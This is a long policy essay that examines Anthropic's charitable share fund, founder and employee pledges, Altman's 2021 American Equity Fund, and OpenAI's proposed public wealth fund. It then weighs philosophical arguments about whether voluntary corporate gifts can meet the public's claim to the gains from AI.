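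Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was warmer about the commitment, welcoming it at a time when some billionaires disparage philanthropy. He advised the fund to support effective nonprofits that already exist, and warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed that success in business had made them wise about giving. He said he would wait for evidence before getting too excited, because the plan was still so abstract.

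The harshest of the three is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies. He accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favor while "still holding control and resisting disclosure". The complaint about disclosure may not last, since Anthropic has said it will explain the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. His point about control is harder to answer. Flexibility is a good reason to choose an LLC over a foundation, but Anthropic didn't need to own the LLC to get it, since an independent trust could own one with equally broad powers to pay individuals, support charities and make investments.

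Anthropic may have an innocent reason for still owning the fund. It set up the fund a month before its public offering, and choosing independent trustees takes time. Adding the fund after the offering would have been hard to do without surprising new shareholders. If that was the reason, Anthropic can show it by giving up ownership once the rules are ready.

### The co-founders' pledge

Most of the 20 percent comes from individuals, and much of that from Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to the company, they pledged at its founding to donate 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put their combined holdings at about $99 billion at the last price before the public offering. Faisal reports that the Associated Press valued the pledged 80 percent at $112 billion at the offer price. The pledged shares amount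 to about 8 percent of the company, considerably more than the company has put into its fund.

The Anthropic co-founders' promise is also much weaker. In its filings, the company calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and states that they are not legally binding. The timing, size and recipients of each co-founder's gifts will depend on personal circumstances, taxes and market conditions. The pledges themselves have transferred nothing and would not bind a co-founder's heirs.

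The wording partly reflects legal caution. A company selling shares has to tell investors about anything that might affect the price, and Anthropic lists the donations as a risk because charities that receive many shares may sell them all at once. The filing therefore does not suggest that the co-founders have changed their minds, but it does show that they have not made their pledges binding, which they could have done by signing agreements with charities.

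Founders of technology companies often put off giving because they would lose votes along with their shares. Anthropic's co-founders have less reason to worry about that because most of their voting power comes from their one special Class F share. They could presumably give away most of their fortunes and still run the company, which makes their pledge easier to keep and will leave them with less excuse for a long delay.

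### The employees' donations

About half of Anthropic's employees pledge some of their shares to charity through a program in which the company issues more shares to match them. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports a match of up to 3 to 1. At the maximum rate, an employee who pledges $1 million of shares directs $4 million to charity.

Shareholders already pay for this program. Anthropic recorded an expense of $541 million for it in 2025, about 4 percent of its operating expenses, and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6 percent. Weinberg explains in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the expense is non-cash. The company pays with new shares, so existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

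Citing the final prospectus, 日本時事新聞 reports two batches of matching shares, 30.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and almost 28 million after 30 September. Together they were worth about $4.9 billion at the offer price, only about a third of 1 percent of the company. But Anthropic has actually issued these shares, and it can't recover any that have reached an outside charity.

Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the 20 percent. If the fund accounts for 5 percentage points and the co-founders for about 8, employees' pledges and the match must make up the remaining 7 or so. The matching shares issued in 2026 cover only a fraction of that. The rest must be employees' own shares, matches from earlier years, and donations not yet made.

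| Part of the total | Rough share of the company | What has happened | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's first shares | 5% | Anthropic has moved them to its own subsidiary | Every gift to an outsider |
| Milestone shares (on top of the 20%) | Up to 2% each time | Nothing yet | The board decides each time |
| Co-founders' pledge | About 8% | A stated intention | Each co-founder decides |
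| Employees' pledges and match | About 7% | Anthropic has issued some matching shares | The timing and size of most of the rest |

### Who could change course

Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until it approves a governance structure, after which the fund's managers decide. According to 日本時事新聞, the final prospectus lists the first four managers as chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to improve health care in poorer countries. He also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors.

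Shah's background partly addresses Buchanan's worry about technology executives who think they know how to give money away. The other three people on the list are co-founders of the company, and two of them also sit on its board. Nobody on the list represents the people who might receive the money.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), the trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and a general vote of shareholders elects the other three. The co-founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they can fill those three seats without anyone else's support. The trust's four directors are a majority, so if they agree, they can decide whether the fund pays out and whether it receives its extra 2 percent.

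This arrangement gives the fund some protection. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so they have no personal reason to choose directors who would hold on to the shares. Outside investors would also find it hard to block a gift. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the company, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters.

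The same arrangement leaves outsiders with little power to insist on a gift. The trustees choose their own successors and can renew their one-year terms without limit. One of the five seats was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Directors chosen by the trust have held a board majority only since April 2026, as Kingston notes, so there is very little evidence of how they behave when the public benefit and the share price conflict.

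Before the public offering, a large enough majority of investors could also abolish the trust, Fortune (2026) reported. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the co-founders and employees can now overrule it together, and it will run the company only once enough co-founders have left. For such votes, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on certain limited matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Many of those employees have pledged shares of their own to charity, which might make them reluctant to weaken the fund, but they also own shares that would be worth slightly more without it.

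For now, the fund depends on a small group of people who have publicly said they want to give the money away. Anthropic could change that in the rules it has promised to publish by transferring ownership of the LLC to independent trustees, setting a minimum yearly payout, or making the milestone contributions mandatory. The rules could also include the ban on political spending. That ban appears in the October announcement, but Token Runner found that Anthropic did not repeat it in the S-1.

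## The case for a public fund, as AI leaders make it

A public wealth fund belongs to the public, holds assets such as company shares, and pays for public services or sends money to citizens. The state would decide how to use the money, whereas Anthropic's board decides what the company's own fund gives away. Sam Altman published a detailed plan for a public wealth fund in 2021. He and other AI leaders have since returned to the idea, mostly with fewer figures.

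### The American Equity Fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicts that AI will shift power from people who work to people who own capital. Taxing income has not reduced inequality very well so far, he argues, and it will work "much, much worse" once machines do most of the valuable work. He would tax companies and land instead, because he expects them to hold most of the wealth. His plan, the American Equity Fund, would work like this:

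1. Every company above a certain valuation gives the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value each year. It can simply issue new ones, so it needs no cash.
2. Owners of private land pay 2.5 percent of the land's value each year, in dollars.
3. The fund passes on the dollars and the shares each year to every citizen over 18.
4. Citizens use the money as they like, but they can't sell or borrow against payments they have yet to receive.

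Altman prefers shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. A profit tax would have raised nothing from Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when it reported a loss, but 2.5 percent of its shares would have been worth about $25 billion at the time. Altman also thinks people who own part of the country's companies will want those companies to succeed.

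Transferring 2.5 percent a year to citizens would leave the original shareholders with about 78 percent of the company after ten years and half after 27. But citizens could sell their shares, and people with money to invest would probably buy many of them. Ownership might then stay nearly as concentrated as before, although the sellers would have the cash and would get more shares the next year.

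Altman considers several ways companies might escape the tax. A company that moved abroad would still be taxed if enough of its revenue came from America. A private company with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue could put off paying for a limited number of years, until it sold shares to the public. He worries more that companies would lower their market value, and so their tax, by paying money out to shareholders instead of investing it.

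He also wants a constitutional amendment to set the range of permitted tax rates, so that voters can't keep raising their own payments. If the range included a minimum, the amendment would also stop a later Congress from abolishing the tax, which would give citizens a much firmer claim than any AI company has offered them.

Altman thanks Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the windfall clause, for reading a draft. He also thanks Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's co-founders.

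### How Altman gets to $13,500

Altman estimates that within a decade, each of 250 million American adults would receive about $13,500 a year, almost exactly the amount his assumptions imply.

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
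| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

Half of the payment depends on the doubling. If values had stayed at their 2021 level, each adult would get $6,800. Altman points out that American companies have, on average, at least doubled in value each decade over the past century, but he concedes that land values would have to rise somewhat faster than they have historically. The table's figures also include tax from every American company, even though he would exempt those below a certain size.

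The assumed 15 percent fall in prices looks too small. Suppose investors normally receive 4 percent of a share's price each year in dividends and buybacks, plus growth. If a permanent tax takes 2.5 percent of their holding each year, they will need payouts of 6.5 percent to do as well as before, so the price has to fall by 38 percent. The same reasoning applies to land, with rent in place of dividends. A fall of only 15 percent would make sense if payouts had been about 14 percent a year, far more than most companies pay. With a 38 percent fall, the payment drops to about $9,800, or $4,900 if values also fail to double.

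Altman's timetable is optimistic as well. He would phase the tax in gradually and charge the full 2.5 percent only after the economy had grown by half. By his account, the economy took 13 years to grow that much before 2019. Doing so within a decade would require growth of more than 4 percent a year, which he expects AI to make possible.

Most of the $4,900 a year for every adult would come from landowners and from companies that don't develop AI. OpenAI was worth $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), so Altman's tax would take about $21 billion of its shares a year. It would take about $44 billion from Anthropic, at its value after the first day of public trading. Together that is about $240 a year for each of the roughly 270 million adults now in the United States. AI developers would therefore have to become many times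 more valuable before a fund that relied on them alone could pay anything close to what Altman projected.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

Five years later, in April 2026, OpenAI published a twelve-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It covers much more than ownership, including a trial of the four-day working week. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes its paragraph on a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI.

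OpenAI doesn't say where the fund's first money would come from. It wants policymakers and AI companies to "work together to determine how to best seed the Fund". Fortune (2026) describes the proposed fund as nationally managed and seeded partly by AI companies. The fund could buy a mix of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI. Its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens".

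Unlike a claim on one developer, a fund that invests this widely will still grow if competition keeps AI developers' profits low and their customers gain most, because it will own shares in those customers. It could also own shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia. Gardels adds that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all shares, so most people gain little when share prices rise. A public fund would give them a stake even if they have no savings.

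But OpenAI leaves open almost everything that would determine how much people receive, including the size of the fund, how much each company should contribute, and whether contributions would be compulsory. Even the payments to citizens are optional, since OpenAI says only that they "could" be made. On its webpage for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". It invited comments, received more than 400 responses by June, and offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on these and related ideas.

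That is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but it is less specific than the plan OpenAI's chief executive had published five years earlier, even though the company had since become far richer and the technology far more advanced.

### From a tax to a donation

The largest change since 2021 is that contributions might be voluntary. Altman's first plan was a tax that every large company would have had to pay. OpenAI's 2026 paper allows for a fund that starts with gifts, and the company has reportedly offered a gift.

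| | Altman's plan, 2021 | OpenAI's paper, April 2026 | Reported offer to the government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Large companies and landowners | AI companies in part, the rest left open | OpenAI, and perhaps its rivals |
| How much | 2.5% of value every year | Left open | 1% to 5% of OpenAI's shares |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Left open | No |
| What citizens receive | Shares and dollars every year | Possibly the fund's returns | A share of returns, on terms not yet known |

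A single donation of 5 percent is about what Altman's tax would have taken from OpenAI in its first two years. The tax would then have taken another 2.5 percent every year.

The two designs also pay people differently. The American Equity Fund would give away its new shares every year, so it would need a constant supply from companies. The 2026 fund could keep its shares and distribute only what they earn. That would protect people who would otherwise sell their shares at once, but payments would start much smaller because an asset's annual return is a small part of its value.

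In the same paper, OpenAI also proposes higher capital gains taxes (taxes on the profit from selling shares or other assets) for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI, The Decoder reports. Congress could put the revenue into the fund, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't require that, since it leaves open where the fund's initial money would come from.

### The talks with Trump and Sanders

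OpenAI had been discussing donating a 1 to 5 percent stake with White House officials for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. If so, the talks began well before the company published its April paper. The plan would not use taxpayers' money.

Politicians took up the idea in public in June 2026. Altman asked to meet Senator Sanders just after Sanders announced his plan for 50 percent public ownership. According to people with knowledge of the meeting, cited in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026), Altman said he wanted to help Sanders make the case for public ownership but couldn't support 50 percent.

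The same week, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that such a plan "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", Cappelletti and Kim write. He added that it "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later in June he said of the American people that it "would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI as companies the government might take stakes in. Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

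By July the stake under discussion was 5 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the Financial Times, adds that other AI companies would donate similar stakes. OpenAI reportedly wanted to stay on good terms with the administration and limit political damage, according to the same report. The public would gain as much from the shares whatever the motive, but OpenAI would have less reason to give them if the political pressure eased before it had signed anything.

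By early December 2026, no donation of OpenAI's shares was publicly known to have followed, but the administration has kept buying into other companies. It had stakes in 41 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump has talked about adding Nvidia.

The government's stake in Intel suggests that a company's consent may mean little in such deals. The chipmaker gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares in 2025, along with warrants, which are rights to buy more. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board materials that later came out in a shareholder lawsuit. According to those materials, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and he was advised that "rejection will have consequences". The government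 had promised Intel grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes American chipmaking, and could use them as leverage.

OpenAI's case is different so far, because the company seems to have approached the government first. But if an administration can press companies into giving up shares, the public's stake will depend on which companies it presses and what it offers them in return. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have applied one rate to every large company, whatever its relations with the president.

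Government ownership alone would not put money in anyone's bank account. Stan found no legal mechanism for giving Americans a stake in OpenAI. Congress would have to decide who benefits from the shares and whether the government may sell them to pay for something else.

### What 5 percent would pay each adult

Five percent of OpenAI was worth $42.5 billion at the June 2026 valuation of $850 billion. Divided among 270 million adults, that is about $157 each. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4 percent of their value each year, every adult would get $6.30 a year. At a return of 7 percent, the payment would be $11. If the donation were 1 percent of the company, each adult would get $1.26 a year at the 4 percent rate.

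Contributions from rivals would raise the payout, but it would still be small. If Anthropic also gave the fund a 5 percent stake, counted at its first-day value, the combined stake would be worth $130 billion and pay each adult about $19 a year.

Supporters can fairly answer that the stake is meant to grow. If the government had received 5 percent of Anthropic when the company was small, the shares would now be worth many times as much. But for 5 percent of OpenAI to pay every adult $1,000 a year at a 4 percent return, the company would have to be worth $135 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A fund that also collected a yearly tax from thousands of companies, as Altman first suggested, could pay that much without any single company growing so large.

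A donated stake could still be useful despite the small payments. If spent on people who had lost work, $1.7 billion a year (4 percent of OpenAI's stake) would give 100,000 of them $17,000 each. That is a much more modest aim than giving the whole country a share in the wealth from AI.

### Amodei, Musk and the OpenAI Foundation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has emphasized taxes more than donated shares. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the political influence they would bring, as Fortune (2026) reports. He wrote that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away their wealth and power, and cited Rockefeller and Carnegie as industrialists who had felt an obligation to society.

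He also appealed to billionaires' self-interest. If they don't support a good tax on AI wealth, he wrote, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, 2026). This argument is more believable than an appeal to generosity because it explains why rich people might support a tax on themselves. But it gives them a reason to support one only while they fear something worse.

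In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei expects much of the workforce to need long-term support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give each person investments of their own. He believes rapid growth would make all this affordable by creating far more income and wealth to tax.

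Amodei doesn't give a rate, define a relevant company, or say how large the accounts would be. His condition is also hard to apply, because economists could argue for years over whether job losses were permanent. Altman's tax would start at a low rate soon after Congress passed it and rise with the size of the economy, regardless of job losses.

Elon Musk's promise in October 2026 to give SpaceX shares to children needs no legislation, because he already owns the shares. Divided among the roughly 73 million children in the United States, every $10 billion of shares would come to about $137 per child. A child who kept the shares might do well. But children born later would get nothing unless he gave again. One advantage of a fund that keeps its assets and pays out only the returns is that it could pay those children too.

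The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million commitment includes work on ways to share windfall gains. The sum is less than a dollar per American adult, so it will matter mainly if it produces a design that a legislature or company adopts. The work is needed because OpenAI's own paper leaves so much unsettled.

### What the companies have asked legislators for

The companies' dealings with legislators are better evidence of whether they want a tax than essays and policy papers are. Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved quite differently on AI law in general.

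In its 2025 proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for protection from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" that would keep people from benefiting from AI. That October, Fortune reported, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has used his own money to back Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

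Amodei says Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose more about safety. He now wants to require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block those that fail. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules.

These records are better evidence of the companies' views on safety rules than on taxes. A company could sincerely oppose safety rules and support a tax, so OpenAI's resistance to regulation doesn't prove that its fund proposal is insincere. Anthropic's support for safety laws is also weak evidence that it would back a tax on its own shares. Publishing safety documents costs very little compared with the $44 billion a year that Anthropic would owe under Altman's 2021 plan, and Amodei's list of laws that Anthropic supported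 includes no tax.

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats OpenAI's paper as marketing and argues that the company undermines concrete steps toward the paper's ideals. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation. Altman's meeting with Sanders counts somewhat against both readings, because Altman sought him out even though Sanders's plan would cost OpenAI's shareholders far more than Altman's own offer. But agreeing with Sanders on the general idea committed Altman to nothing, and he rejected the only figure under discussion.

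The AI leaders' best reply is that only a law can bind every competitor. This is convincing for a permanent tax, which could cut a company's share price by more than a third, by the calculation above. Few investors would accept that from one company if they could buy shares in a competitor without the tax.

This argument is much less convincing for a single gift of 5 percent. Anthropic set aside that much on its own in October 2026, and investors still bought about $81 billion of its shares a month later.

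The reply also implies that these companies should be lobbying for the law they say is necessary. OpenAI could publish a draft bill that specifies a rate, and Amodei could say which companies he would tax and how heavily. Even without Congress, OpenAI could sign a contract to hand over 5 percent only once named rivals agreed to do the same, much like the shared windfall clause in Bova and colleagues' model.

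## The case against relying on gifts

Some critics would object to a company's gift even if the company paid every dollar on time. Their objection is about who decides, and it runs like this:

1. People have a claim to a share of the gains from AI, because public money paid for research behind it, because companies built it from people's writing and labor, or because people bear the harm it does.
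2. A claim is something its holder can demand.
3. Nobody can demand a gift that the donor is free to withhold.
4. So even a generous pledge, kept in full, does not meet the claim.

Most critics rely on only part of this argument, and each step is open to dispute.

### Do people have a claim on AI's gains?

Senator Sanders wants half of AI companies' shares partly because he thinks everyone helped to make AI. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) reports his argument that companies owe something for training their models on the whole of what people have written and created. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, argues that AI's benefits belong to the whole culture because public spending on schools and literacy made AI possible.

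Technology writer Ben Werdmuller, a critic of the companies, raises a difficult question for this view in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. He asks whether personal computers, spreadsheets and the iPhone, which also changed the world, should each have come with a wealth fund. Their makers relied on public research and educated customers too, and owed the public only taxes. If innovators keep as little of the value they create as Nordhaus estimated, the public also already gets most of the gains through lower prices.

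Sanders's supporters can answer that an AI company uses authors' works in bulk to make a product that can compete with them, whereas a spreadsheet company didn't copy accountants' work to build the spreadsheet. But this is mainly a reason to pay authors. Justifying an equal share for every citizen requires a further premise, perhaps that nobody can trace who contributed what and an equal split is the fairest approximation. The argument also applies outside the US, since a novelist in Lagos contributed as much as one in Vermont, but a US fund would pay only Americans.

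Publicly funded research gives the public a narrower claim that is easier to calculate. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, by Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that companies could contribute shares according to how much publicly funded research and infrastructure they use. The government could ask for shares in return for future support, which would avoid the objection that it can't change the terms of research it funded decades ago. Better Than Random's *Wind of change* reports that in 2025 the government turned $8.9 billion of Intel's grants into shares at $20.47 each, which later traded at around $120.

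Werdmuller's answer to his question is that AI will cost people their jobs. That supports a claim to compensation, which depends on what people lose and has little to do with what a company earns. On this view, a company that put a million people out of work would owe them a great deal even if it never made a profit. Such a claim is hard to administer because somebody has to work out whose job AI took. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, thinks this may be harder than making the payments, according to eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Typists who lost their jobs to word processors received no share of the software companies, though one might argue that they should have.

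None of these grounds determines whether the public's share should be 5 percent or 50. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to hand over half their stock. A survey can't settle what people are owed, but because the figure is a matter of judgment, it matters whether voters or the companies choose it.

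### Why it matters to be able to demand it

Suppose a company owes the public $10 billion and nobody can force it to pay. The public then depends on the company's choice, even if the company pays in full and so seems to have settled its debt.

The philosopher Philip Pettit draws on Roman ideas about slavery. The Romans thought a free person could choose how to act whatever anyone else wished, but a slave could not, Pettit writes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". Even if a kind master never interfered, the slave still had to stay in his favor. Pettit calls this condition domination, and it comes in degrees.

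How far an AI company dominates a person who receives its grants depends on how much she needs the money and whether she could get it elsewhere. A single payment of $157, each American adult's share of 5 percent of OpenAI, would not make anyone dependent on the company, but a grant that provides most of a household's income could. Pettit's argument is therefore strongest in the future that AI companies themselves warn about, in which many people can no longer earn a living.

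Pettit also thinks the form of a legal right matters. In *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?* (2007), he favors a payment that goes to everyone, so that those who rely on it need not present themselves as "a class apart: people who depend on others’ goodwill". A government benefit can also fail that standard if claimants have to persuade an official that they deserve it.

Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, is sympathetic to much of this but doubts that freedom from domination should matter so much in deciding what the law owes people. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he puts more weight on people's objection to being treated as someone's inferior. On his view, a grant might be objectionable because it sets the company above the recipient, even if she doesn't fear losing the money.

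### Two people with the same income

Two insurance clerks, Ruth and Elena, lose their jobs to AI, and each then receives $12,000 a year. Ruth receives hers under a statute that covers everyone in her position, while Elena's is a grant from an AI company's fund. In an ordinary year, the source of the money doesn't affect what either can buy.

Then one year the money doesn't arrive. Ruth can appeal, and if an official has misread the law, a judge can order the payment. Elena can write to the fund. Its managers may reply kindly, but if they have decided that malaria nets would do more good, she has no grounds for complaint. (They may even be right about the nets.)

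Later, a legislator asks Elena to testify in favor of a bill that would raise the company's taxes. Nobody at the company has threatened her, but she wonders whether testifying would be wise. Ruth can testify on any bill without worrying about her $12,000.

Lawmakers could also cut Ruth's payment, possibly sooner than the company would cut Elena's. But they would have to vote in public and change the rule for everyone it covers, and Ruth could vote against them at the next election. So even if her income were no safer than Elena's, she would have some say over it.

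Elena has some advantages. The fund might have started paying her within weeks, while Ruth waited two years for the law to pass. And if the company had signed a ten-year contract with Elena, she could sue for her money much as Ruth can.

### When a gift becomes a right

A voluntary act can therefore give people a claim. According to eNCA, Elon Musk criticized Anthropic's fund and recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", then pledged one SpaceX share to every American child, a gift worth about $10.5 billion. The children have no claim to the shares until he delivers them, but after that they will own them and he can't take them back. The Future of Life Institute's plan for a fund in which everyone holds a share from birth would work similarly, with companies contributing voluntarily and individuals holding the claims.

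The democratic objection is therefore weaker against gifts that donors have already made, or bound themselves to make, than against money they still control. A windfall clause would fall in between. The distributor could demand payment from the company, but the intended recipients could not demand anything from the distributor unless its rules allowed it.

Anthropic's fund is still largely discretionary. Wolfolds describes the trade-off in its LLC as "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary", though Anthropic has said it will report on what the fund does. The OpenAI Foundation looks better because it is a separate nonprofit. But while OpenAI was planning its restructuring, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the nonprofit would in effect be a corporate foundation serving the company's interests. His group wanted the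 nonprofit's assets to go to new charities. That would take the decisions away from OpenAI, but the public would have to rely on the goodwill of the charities' directors.

### Giving as a form of power

A large donor also has power over people who receive none of the money. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that big philanthropy turns private wealth into influence over public matters. According to Stanford Economic Review's *Philanthropy's Power Problem* (2026), he holds the state partly responsible when that influence comes at the expense of democratic decisions.

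The state usually helps pay for such gifts. If an American company gives $10 billion to charity and can deduct all of it, it saves $2.1 billion in federal tax at the 21 percent rate. The Treasury in effect pays about a fifth of the gift but has no say in where it goes. Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations, however. He thinks they can justify their privileges by funding long, risky experiments that companies and elected officials would avoid.

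In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that the influence of the rich can be undemocratic even when they mean well and stay out of elections and lawmaking. Suppose an AI company's fund spent $5 billion a year on retraining workers. Colleges would design courses to win its grants, and the company would be making education policy that nobody had voted for. Wolfolds expects something like this because "nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". Saunders-Hastings doesn't conclude that the rich should stop giving. Boesch (2024), in *Private virtues, public vices*, reads her later book as saying that good giving means paying attention to how a donation affects a society's democratic ideals.

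Some evidence suggests that big donors want to influence policy. *Policy Plutocrats* (2016) found that more than half of almost 200 leading philanthropists had serious policy ambitions, but also that these donors were funding organizations that speak for marginalized people. The philosopher Sally Haslanger thinks the rich have undermined democracy by buying their way into cultural and scientific institutions. But she writes in *The problem with philanthropy* (2020) that private giving brings important relief where states fail and can support resistance movements. Majorities can also neglect people, and sometimes only a donor is willing to help them.

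People are already arguing about whose values will steer the giving of AI money. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it will do the most good. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked Dario Amodei for having written in 2010 that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Budowich had political reasons to pick out that sentence, and Amodei's judgment is not monstrous, since health planners also have to make judgments of this kind when they choose between programs. But in 2010 Amodei was explaining a personal donation, and he is now one of the four people due to manage a fund worth about $100 billion. People who disagree with his view of infant deaths might reasonably want a vote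 on how that fund is spent.

OpenAI's leaders had similar ideas about who should decide. In the company's early days, Altman proposed using its technology for the good of the world. Salvaggio quotes him as saying that "the five of us would decide" when it wasn't obvious what that meant.

### Why Huang and Manning want to act earlier

In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project in August 2024, Huang and Manning argue that even a binding commitment to pay would pay out too late. Huang co-founded the project, which works on giving the public more say over new technology, and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies her argument concerns.

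Huang and Manning mainly criticize the windfall clause, with its threshold of 1 percent of gross world product. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4 percent of gross world product at its peak in the 1970s, and the US government broke it up. Huang and Manning expect governments to break up or nationalize a far larger AI company before it owed a windfall. If governments couldn't, the company might be powerful enough to ignore its promise, so the clause would achieve little in either case.

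This leaves out the possibility that governments could break up such a company but choose to tolerate it because it pays. Huang and Manning also greatly understate what the clause would require. They write that a company with profits of 10 percent of gross world product would donate about 1.81 percent of those profits. The 1.81 percent is a share of gross world product, so the company would owe about 18 percent of its profits. At today's output, that is $2.2 trillion a year, or about $260 for every person on earth. Their main objection still stands, though, because the company would keep nearly $10 trillion a year and the political influence that sum can buy.

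Huang and Manning propose predistribution, which means shaping who owns and controls assets before income arises, instead of transferring income afterwards. Their later essay describes two futures. In one, a few people own the AI systems while everyone else lives on a basic income and hopes that nobody reduces it. The essay calls these people "dependents". In the other, people everywhere are "participants" who have skills, AI tools and a share of the capital before AI takes over much of the work.

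Huang and Manning take this contrast from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who thought a welfare state could leave ownership in a few hands while topping up everyone else's income. He preferred a "property-owning democracy" in which capital and education were widely spread. Huang and Manning's historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning American soldiers access to education, housing and business loans.

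They also worry about the effect on governments. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has to give them some attention. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it could treat citizens as clients who receive benefits. This is a good argument against relying on a company's payments, but it also counts against the national AI wealth fund that Huang and Manning suggest, because a government living on dividends from AI shares would need its citizens' work just as little.

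Huang and Manning's other proposals include training people to use AI, giving everyone a basic allocation of computing power, and giving truck drivers shares in the companies that replace them. Training would help if AI leaves people plenty to do. Huang and Manning acknowledge that if AI automated all work, people would need to own some of it.

The boundary between predistribution and redistribution is blurry. The political scientist Jacob Hacker, who popularized the term "predistribution" in 2011, used it for reforms that make market rewards more equal before the government taxes anyone. O'Neill (2019), in *Power, Predistribution, and Social Justice*, argues that policies don't sort neatly into the two types and are better judged by their aims or effects. For example, a law that makes companies hand over shares takes wealth from current shareholders and also changes who will receive future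 profits. Vogel and Malhotra (2025), in *The Predistribution Solution*, count greater equality of power among the aims of predistribution. By that standard, one SpaceX share per child would achieve very little, and Anthropic's fund has so far achieved nothing because the company still controls the shares.

### Do pledges buy off taxes and regulation?

Companies can also promise to share profits to avoid something more expensive. Anthropic announced its fund while it was preparing a record share sale and the public was turning against AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The timing fits Zuckerman's suspicion that the companies want insurance against regulation. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, describing OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper as "comms work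 to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He would have been more impressed if the industry had put its lobbying money behind the paper's ideas.

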